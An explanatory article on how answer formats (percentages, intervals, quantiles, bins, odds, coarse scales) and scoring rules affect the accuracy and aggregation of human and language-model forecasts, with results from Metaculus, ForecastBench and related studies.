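# How Answer Formats Change the Accuracy and the Combining of Machine Forecasts

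## What an answer format is and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating how likely a future event is, or how large a future quantity will be, by weighing the evidence case by case instead of relying on one fixed statistical model. People have long done this, including "superforecasters", who earned that name with consistently accurate forecasts in tournaments. Large language models now do it too, and can answer a thousand questions in a day.

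An answer format is the form in which a forecaster is asked to answer, including the range of allowed values and the steps between them. It may be a percentage, odds, a single number, an interval, a set of quantiles, or a probability for each of several bins. The format can change the forecaster's answer and how accurate it appears, and it limits what can be done with the answer later, such as averaging it with other forecasts.

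### One question, five formats

Metaculus, a platform that scores forecasts made by people and programs, asked in 2026 what the US national average price of regular gasoline would be for April. The price was $4.103 a gallon, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). The table shows five ways of asking that question to an invented forecaster whose beliefs stay the same.

| Format | What the forecaster must give | Answer |
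|---|---|---|
| Probability | Chance that the price exceeds $4.00 | 40% |
| Single value | The price | $3.90 |
| Interval | A range with a 90% chance of containing the price | $3.40 to $4.60 |
| Quantiles | The prices at five stated probabilities | p5 $3.40, p25 $3.70, p50 $3.90, p75 $4.15, p95 $4.60 |
| Bins | A probability for each price band | under $3.50: 12%; $3.50 to $4.00: 48%; $4.00 to $4.50: 31%; over $4.50: 9% |

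A quantile is the value below which the forecaster expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability. A p95 of $4.60 means the forecaster sees a 95% chance of a price below $4.60. The p50 is the median.

The 40% is a complete answer to one narrow question, but it reveals little else about what the forecaster believes. Someone who is nearly sure of a price around $3.95 could give it, and so could someone who expects $3.00 with a serious risk of a jump to $6.00. The single value, $3.90, includes no uncertainty, and it could be the forecaster's median, their average or the price they think most likely, which differ when the risks are lopsided. The interval shows uncertainty but not the shape of the distribution. Unless the question specifies a 5% chance of the price falling on each side of the interval, two people with identical beliefs can give different intervals.

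Intervals can be checked over many questions by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If a forecaster gives a hundred 90% intervals and only 70 contain the outcome, the ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence, which is called overprecision.

Quantiles and bins can be converted into the other answers, at least roughly. Here $4.00 lies two-fifths of the way from the p50 to the p75. If the forecaster spreads probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles, the chance of a price below $4.00 is about 50% plus two-fifths of 25%, or 60%, which leaves 40% above. The conversion does not work in reverse, because the 40% alone is not enough to determine the median.

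### The kind of answer, the scale and the score

People who compare formats often treat three decisions as one: what kind of answer to ask for, what range and steps to allow, and how to score the result. For example, the instructions that Metaculus gives its own forecasting programs for yes/no questions end by asking for a final line reading "Probability: ZZ%", from 0 to 100. The kind of answer is a percentage, and the two-letter placeholder suggests whole-number steps, which nudges a program that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 towards either 0% or 1%.

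Metaculus could keep the percentage and change only the scale, by inviting decimals or by offering the choices 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Those choices form a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by the same factor, while each step on a linear scale, such as 1%, 2%, 3%, adds the same amount. The scoring rule is chosen separately from the scale. Metaculus uses log-based scores, while *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to the same kind of percentage.

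An unsuitable answer scale can let forecasters raise their scores without knowing more about the question. Metaculus once asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a particular month and treated the answer as continuous, although deliveries come in whole numbers and the question had 152 possible outcomes. Some makers of forecasting programs raised their scores by putting all their probability on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky curve a "porcupine distribution" and now converts such questions to a discrete scale. Human participants draw their curves by clicking on a screen, so they could hardly have done the same.

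Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. This keeps the scores finite, but according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, it also lets programs avoid the penalty for their worst answers.

### Odds, log-odds and calibration

Odds express a probability p as p/(1 − p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds with no lower limit.

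Log-odds stretch the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 51% raises the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% raises them by 0.70. Going from 1% down to 0.001% lowers them by 6.9, though the percentage falls by less than one point.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 50 events and 8 of them happen, the observed rate is 16% and the forecasts were too low. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

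Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes. A program that answered 33% every time would have had perfect calibration, but its forecasts would not have separated likely events from unlikely ones. A good score has to reward both calibration and this ability to separate events.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 30% and states 30% expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Stating 0% improves the expected score to 0.30,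 so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The Brier score squares the distance: (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o the outcome. Now the honest 30% has an expected score of 0.21 and the exaggerated 0% still has 0.30. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The p(1 − p) part reflects uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The squared part is a penalty that is zero only when f equals p. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The program that always forecast 33% in the spring tournament would have scored 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22, which is barely better.

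The day before the 2026 Senate election in Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance of winning, and the prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230 and Polymarket's was (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325. The figures come from *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company. Over 16 races, it reported average scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, with Alaska still undecided. A Republican win in that one race would have raised the superforecasters' average by about a quarter, to 0.108.

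Brier scores are hard to interpret because they are in units of squared probability. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, March 2026) proposed the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and the best possible value is 0. For Iowa, the superforecasters scored ln 0.52 = −0.65 and Polymarket scored ln 0.43 = −0.84. Many writers reverse the sign, as the reference page *Scoring Rules* does, so that lower is better. Metaculus's head-to-head score is based on the log score. When a question resolves Yes, it equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability to the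 other's, so the Iowa forecasts would have put the superforecasters 19 points ahead.

The Brier score and the log score mostly agree for ordinary probabilities, but they differ over rare events, such as when one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.001%.

| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
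| 0.001% | 0.0000000001 | 0.99998 | −0.00001 | −11.51 |

Both forecasters have a Brier score of almost zero if the event doesn't happen. If it does, their Brier scores differ by only 0.02, but their log scores differ by 6.9, which would be 691 points for a single question on Metaculus's scale.

The Brier score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.001% and a forecaster says 1%, a thousandfold exaggeration, the expected loss from the error is about 0.0001. It would take almost a thousand such mistakes to equal Polymarket's loss to the superforecasters on Iowa alone. The opposite mistake, saying 0.001% when the true chance is 1%, has exactly the same expected loss. Under the log score, the expected loss is 0.010 for the exaggeration and 0.059 for the understatement, about six times as much. So a ranking by Brier score contains almost no information about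 who can tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk. A ranking by log score does contain it, but a forecaster who answers 0% to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

### Scoring a number

The obvious measure for a single value is the absolute error. The invented forecaster said $3.90 and the price was $4.103, so the error was 20.3 cents.

Quantiles need a lopsided measure, the pinball loss. For a quantile at level τ (0.95 for the p95), with stated value q and outcome y, the loss is

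τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it.

The forecaster's p95 was $4.60 and the price came in 49.7 cents lower, so the loss is 0.05 × 0.497 = 0.025. Had the price reached $5.00, 40 cents above the p95, the loss would have been 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Outcomes above the p95 should be rare, but setting it too low makes these large losses more frequent, while setting it too high adds a little to the loss each time the price falls below it. The expected loss is lowest when the chance of a higher outcome is exactly 5%, so the true quantile is the best answer. Across all five quantiles, the forecaster's average loss is 0.055. The same formula scores an interval by treating its two ends as quantiles.

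The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a whole distribution. Imagine asking for the probability that the price will be at or below $3.00, then $3.01, then $3.02 and so on, scoring each answer with the Brier rule and adding up the results. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the stated probability of an outcome at or below x, and H(x) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upwards. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who spreads probability evenly from $3.40 to $4.60. The thresholds below $4.103 contribute 0.703³/(3 × 1.2²) = 0.080 and those above it contribute 0.497³/(3 × 1.2²) = 0.028, for a CRPS of 0.109 dollars. For someone who names a single price with complete certainty, CRPS is just the absolute error, so a flat $3.90 earns 0.203. The vague range beats the precise guess. Pinball loss and CRPS are close relatives: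 averaged over a fine, even set of quantiles, twice the pinball loss equals the CRPS.

The log score also works for numbers, but it uses the forecast's probability density at the outcome, which here is probability per dollar. The even spread from $3.40 to $4.60 has a density of 1/1.2 = 0.83 and a log score of −0.18, while an even spread from $4.00 to $4.20 has a density of 5 and a log score of 1.61. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, densities can exceed 1, so log scores can exceed 0, which is why Metaculus limits how sharp a forecast may be. If the outcome falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores only the probability the forecast gave to that side, as it would for a yes/no question.

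CRPS depends on the whole distribution, while the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome. Metaculus calls these global and local scores, and it considered both before choosing a logarithmic one. For example, two forecasters use bins 50 cents wide, and each gives 10% to the bin from $4.00 to $4.50, where the price landed. The first puts the remaining 90% in the bin just below, and the second puts it in the bin from $2.00 to $2.50. Both get a log score of ln 0.10 = −2.30. Adding up Brier scores at the bin edges, a coarse version of CRPS, gives 0.81 for the near miss and 3.24 for the far one, where lower is better. Whether a near miss deserves credit depends on how the forecast will be used, but for a budget it usually does.

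### How language models make forecasts

A language model can answer a forecasting question from memory, but the systems that compete with people run the model inside what Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls a scaffold, a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts and tools. Metaculus runs a simple version with dozens of models. The program searches the news, then gives the model the question, some background, the exact criteria for Yes and No, and a summary of the articles. In the prompt, the model is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. It has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes, then give its probability on the last line. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The program does this five times and submits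 a combination of the five answers.

Competitors build more around the same core. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel and built full distributions from percentiles for numerical questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* pages, good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. Most winners also recalibrate the model's probability and cap it at a minimum and a maximum, so the scored probability often differs from the one the model wrote.

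### Machines and skilled humans in late 2026

The best of these systems improved quickly and now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asks for probabilities on questions whose answers are not yet known. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others are generated from data series such as share prices or protest counts. In the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters clearly outperformed the best model on 200 questions (p < 0.001). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that by October 2025 the gap was modest, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101.

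The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was not significantly less accurate than the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The differences for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also not significant.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas in practice they discuss and revise their forecasts. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result. FRI acknowledges that its statistical method for linking the 2024 forecasts to later ones becomes less reliable with time.

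Its other criticism is about copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, calculated that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were shown. This is a good reason for caution about the market questions, but a much weaker one for the questions from data series, which have no market price to copy. On those questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard in July.

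Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season and hiding their answers from the programs. The team of the ten best programs had an average head-to-head score of −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer (p = 0.935). On yes/no questions, −20.03 would mean that the programs typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, in relative terms, and −0.26 would mean about 0.25% lower. The professionals keep a small edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every program. The summer difference is too small to detect, but this doesn't prove that the two teams are equal, because scores vary a great deal from question to question.

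Results in open competition are similar. On 20 August 2026, programs held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with one of the competing firms, and a year earlier he had written that language models could not match the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

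He also names areas where the success may not carry over. Experts he spoke to thought that machines were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Progress in AI has also repeatedly surprised both human and machine forecasters. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics within the year. AI did solve one, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0.

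ForecastBench's parity result is based entirely on probability forecasts. FRI planned to add quantile questions in the fall of 2026, along with a new round of superforecasters. Metaculus's seasons mix formats, but 63 of the 99 questions that both teams answered in the spring were yes/no, 27 were numerical and 9 were multiple-choice. There is therefore still little evidence on machine forecasts in any format other than a percentage.

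## Asking for a probability: how fine the scale should be

The coarsest way to forecast a yes/no question is to answer Yes or No. A forecaster can also pick from a few categories, such as "unlikely", "even chance" and "likely", or give a number on a scale with 10, 20 or 100 steps. More steps let forecasters express their beliefs more precisely. The usual objection is that the extra steps may add no information, because nobody can tell a 61% event from a 62% event.

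### What rounding costs in theory

Rounding raises (worsens) a forecaster's expected Brier score by (f − p)², where p is the probability they believe and f is the rounded value they have to state. If a well-calibrated forecaster's beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and they always state the nearest allowed value, the average increase is h²/12, where h is the distance between allowed values.

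| Allowed answers | h | Average extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No (0%) or Yes (100%) | 1 | 0.083 |
| Two categories, read as 25% and 75% | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Three equal categories | 0.33 | 0.0093 |
| Seven equal categories | 0.14 | 0.0017 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

For comparison, the superforecasters beat Polymarket by 0.015 on the 2026 Senate races. Using two categories would reduce accuracy by more than that lead, and using seven would reduce it by about a ninth of the lead. Steps of five points barely reduce it.

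Unlike this ideal forecaster, real forecasters make many forecasts near 0% and 100%, where wide categories reduce accuracy most. They are also often overconfident, in which case rounding can help, for example by lowering a forecast of 99% to 93%.

### What rounding cost real forecasters

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy is lost with a coarser scale, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015 and named its top 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters. The 1,832 participants gave percentages on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

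Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score on each question. They based the categories on the language of intelligence reports. "We judge that" implies only that something is more likely than not, which gives two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence give three, and the official list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" gives seven. Such phrases can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30% and wrote to President Kennedy of "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds.

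The table shows the median loss of accuracy, as a percentage of the original Brier score.

| Forecasters | Median Brier score | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

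Better forecasters lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. Untrained people working alone lost very little with seven equal categories. Their median loss of 0.2% was not statistically significant, though their mean loss of 0.5% was. The mean losses for superforecasters were much larger, at 40% with seven categories and 562% with two, but this is partly because they are percentages of very small Brier scores. A forecaster who gives 2% to something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, makes the score twelve times worse but adds less than 0.005 to it.

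Most of the loss in accuracy came from rounding at the ends of the scale. Rounding superforecasters' answers between 43% and 56% to the middle of that band made their median score only 1.0% worse, while rounding answers below 14% or above 86% in the same way made it 32.2% worse. The official US phrases have narrow categories at the ends and wide ones in between, and rounding to them made superforecasters' scores a median of 1.7% worse, against 10.2% for seven equal categories. So where the categories are placed matters as well as how many there are. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme answers improved the median Brier score slightly and the median log score by 7.5%, which suggests that many of those answers were overconfident.

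Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, or steps of about nine percentage points. In their simplest regression, an ordinary forecaster of average skill needed just under four. These figures are probably too low, because a loss is harder to detect in someone who made few forecasts. The project gave a random subset of forecasters an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which raised the number by about two-thirds of a category. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

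People could answer with any of 101 values, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of 10 and another 25% were other multiples of 5. Everyone answered in percentages, so the study shows how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded afterwards, not how the same people would have forecast with only seven phrases to choose from. Friedman and colleagues argue that the difference is small, since choosing a phrase already requires a rough idea of the number.

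### Language models use few of the values

Language models bunch their answers more than people do. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number on a scale from "no confidence at all" to "absolute certainty". Dai and Wang changed the range of the scale but kept the wording fixed.

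On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings, and the models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. These numbers look more like default answers than rounded beliefs. Dai and Wang could inspect the probabilities that two of the models assigned to each number, and over 92% of the probability went to multiples of five.

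Dai and Wang then compared scales by how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, meta-d′, comes from signal detection theory. It starts with a cut-off, such as 90% of the way up the scale, above which a rating counts as high. It then turns the share of correct answers rated high and the share of wrong answers rated high into positions on a bell curve, in standard deviations, and subtracts the second from the first. If a model gives high ratings to 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the result is about 1.4. If both shares are 80%, the result is 0, because the ratings don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

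Metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′, which measures how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by d′ makes it easier to compare models and tasks of different difficulty. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings keep all of the model's information about which answers are right, and 0.8 means that they lose a fifth of it.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
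|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale, including Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added for this comparison only. The advantage over 0–100 was statistically significant each time. It persisted in the one or two models they rechecked when they made the answers more random, gave the model the role of a calibrated forecaster or reversed the labels. The share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the difference comes from the ratings.

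Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five points on the 0–100 scale, where the models already used multiples of five for 89% to 97% of their ratings. The coarser scale therefore loses little detail, and it removes the familiar 90, 95 and 100. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ratings became about as varied as if they were spread evenly over seven values, up from about three.

The result is a weak basis for choosing a forecasting scale because it comes from confidence ratings on questions with known answers, where the model judges its own work. A forecast concerns an event that has not happened yet, and its probability is often well below 50%. The gains were also small, at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 to 0.07 for the other five main models, while the gap between the best and worst of them on the 0–100 scale was 0.30. Part of the 0–20 scale's lead over 0–10 may come from the 90% cut-off,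 since only a 10 is above it on the 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 are above it on the 0–20 scale.

The improvement in calibration is even less certain. Dai and Wang sorted the ratings into ten groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. With groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's average gap on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With groups containing equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick shows the same pattern, so most of the apparent gain comes from the choice of groups.

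### Unusual ranges make the ratings worse

The experiments with unusual ranges show a clearer risk. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, the midpoint is 80. The models did not adjust to this scale and kept their ratings near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. Starting the scale at 20 did no significant harm, but starting it at 40 harmed most models.

Dai and Wang also tried ranges without round endpoints (0–73, 14–86 and 7–79), which lowered the M-ratio by 0.06 to 0.10. Multiples of five still made up 69% to 83% of the ratings, though they are about a fifth of the allowed values. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the ratings fell clearly outside the range. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top value lowered every model's M-ratio by 0.02.

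### Yes/no answers and graded answers can disagree

Asking a model the same Yes/No question many times and counting the answers gives an estimated probability without a scale, but this fails if the Yes/No form itself changes the judgment. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gave three OpenAI models one proposition, that business model A is better than business model B. Each model judged it 20 times in each of three forms: Yes or No, a five-point Likert scale (ordered labels, typically from strong disagreement to strong agreement), and a number from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered No in the Yes/No form but leaned towards Yes in the other two, so counting its Yes/No answers would have given a probability near 0%. Another model, o4-mini, was fairly consistent. The test used a single proposition without a right answer,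 so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias in a consistent direction across 210 statements about values. Five models answered as survey respondents with given backgrounds. When they rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers fell on the supporting side. When they had to answer Yes or No, support dropped to 60.7%. Much of the drop remained when 1 and 0 replaced the words, with support at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did.

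Lu and colleagues' second experiment used 213 news headlines. The models rated 39.9% as positive on a six-point scale but only 24.6% when choosing between two neutral letters. When asked whether each headline was negative, so that "No" meant positive, they judged 59.3% to be positive. The models therefore leaned both towards negative judgments and towards the word "No". People can lean towards "Yes" instead. The paper cites a survey of Honduran households in which respondents said "Yes" more often in the binary form than on a continuous scale.

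None of these tasks was a forecast, but a bias towards No would be hard to notice in a forecasting tournament, because most questions there resolve No and the bias would often look like good judgment.

### Telling models to avoid round numbers

If models favour round numbers, an obvious remedy is to tell them not to. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 real yes/no forecasting questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The study tried 37 variations on a plain request for a percentage with four models from that period.

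The warning against round numbers made the Brier score worse by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. According to the theoretical table, rounding to the nearest 5% worsens the score by about 0.0002 and rounding to the nearest 10% by about 0.0008, so even eliminating rounding entirely could not have produced a visible improvement. A change of 0.011 must come from chance or from the models moving their forecasts for other reasons.

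The best of the 37 variations was asking the models to think in frequencies. It improved the score by 0.014, which was significant in a simple test but not in the main analysis. In a second round of tests, combinations that included it did not reliably beat the plain request either.

### Asking for several weighted estimates

Another remedy is to ask for several probabilities, each with a weight, and take their weighted average. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared this with asking for a single percentage on everyday scenarios, using 15 set-ups that ranged from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each scenario consisted of a situation and a statement about it. The model estimated how likely the statement was, first without and then with an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely.

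Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers that were either 5% or below or 95% or above in every set-up. The share fell from 25.2% to 14.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 42.0% to 4.9% for the small model OLMo-2. Some of this drop comes from the averaging itself, because an average can stay near 0% or 100% only if almost all of the weight is there. For example, if a model gives 97% half of the weight and spreads the rest over 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% with weights of 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 86%.

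Models can respond less to evidence when asked for five estimates instead of a single percentage. An extra sentence moved OLMo-2's answer an average of 20 points in the right direction when it gave a single percentage, but only about 6 points when it gave five estimates. The drop was much smaller for the stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell from 25.3 points to 22.8, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear change. Taking the estimate with the largest weight, instead of the average, preserved more of the movement in 14 of the 15 set-ups.

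The scenarios have no true probabilities, so we can't tell whether the milder answers were more accurate. Results are mixed on questions that have right answers. Jhang describes a 2023 study in which asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of just one, improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

In the same experiment, Jhang asked for a single percentage twice with an identical prompt, and the two answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 points for the small model Qwen3-8B. A difference between 60% and 65% in single answers from Qwen3-8B is therefore mostly noise.

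### Choosing a scale for ordinary probabilities

For probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%, a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 is the sensible default for both people and models. Anyone who needs a Yes or No can apply a threshold to the percentage afterwards. The case against using only two or three categories is strong, because both the arithmetic and a very large body of human forecasts support it. The case against seven is moderate, because good forecasters lose accuracy but untrained ones lose almost none.

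The evidence for replacing 0–100 with 0–20 is weak. People have little reason to switch, since they can already round as much as they like. Anyone with enough resolved questions to score both versions can easily test the change on models, but Dai and Wang's results suggest at most a small gain. The 0–20 scale also has nothing between 0% and 5%, so it is unsuitable for questions that might involve a risk below 5%.

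The advice against unusual ranges for models rests on one set of experiments, but the worst losses in those experiments were more than three times the largest gain from the 0–20 scale, and using the standard range takes no extra effort. A warning against round numbers is not worth including. Asking for several weighted estimates may be worth testing with a model whose answers are too extreme, provided that someone checks both the top-weighted estimate and the average against outcomes.

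## Asking for very small probabilities: percentages, odds or a logarithmic scale

Whole-number percentages work poorly for very unlikely events because they have no values between 0% and 1%. A 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-a-billion risk both round to 0%.

Allowing decimals fixes this, but the visible range can still influence the answer. On a line from 0 to 100, 5% is close to the left end and looks small, although it means 1 in 20. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. She said she was an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction, then put it at about 15%. In a survey of US adults, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the most common estimate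 was around 1%, but the median was about 15%.

Random error also pushes small answers upwards. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid answers near 0% and 100%. One cause is the end-of-scale effect, which arises because an answer close to 0% has far more room to be too high than too low. If five people all believe the probability is 0.1% but answer 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 2%, their average answer is 0.6%, six times what they believe.

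Specialists have trouble with such scales too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts marked probabilities for a model of oesophageal cancer on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The line gave them too little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks so that they looked neat. Two other methods also failed. The experts found it almost impossible to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. Choosing between lotteries required them to imagine rare or unethical situations, and it took too long for a model that needed thousands of probabilities.

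### The survey beside the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The clearest evidence that the format matters for small probabilities comes from a public survey that FRI ran alongside its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics estimated the risk of various disasters and tried to persuade each other.

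FRI put the same extinction questions to 912 college graduates, and their median answers, in percentages, were close to those of the tournament's participants. FRI then surveyed the same pool of people again, this time showing them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

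| Median estimate for 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X", after the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of total extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Many discussions of this result call the second format, "1 in X", "odds". Strictly, a 1 in X chance equals odds of 1 to X − 1, but the difference is negligible for rare events.

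The lower figures are not obviously more accurate. Spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 1 in 15 million chance is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. If that risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to survive for over a billion years, several times as long as mammals have existed. The survey shows that the way of asking can change the answer enormously, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

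### Did the format or the examples cause the drop?

FRI changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. The respondents were also answering for the second time, which may have changed some minds by itself.

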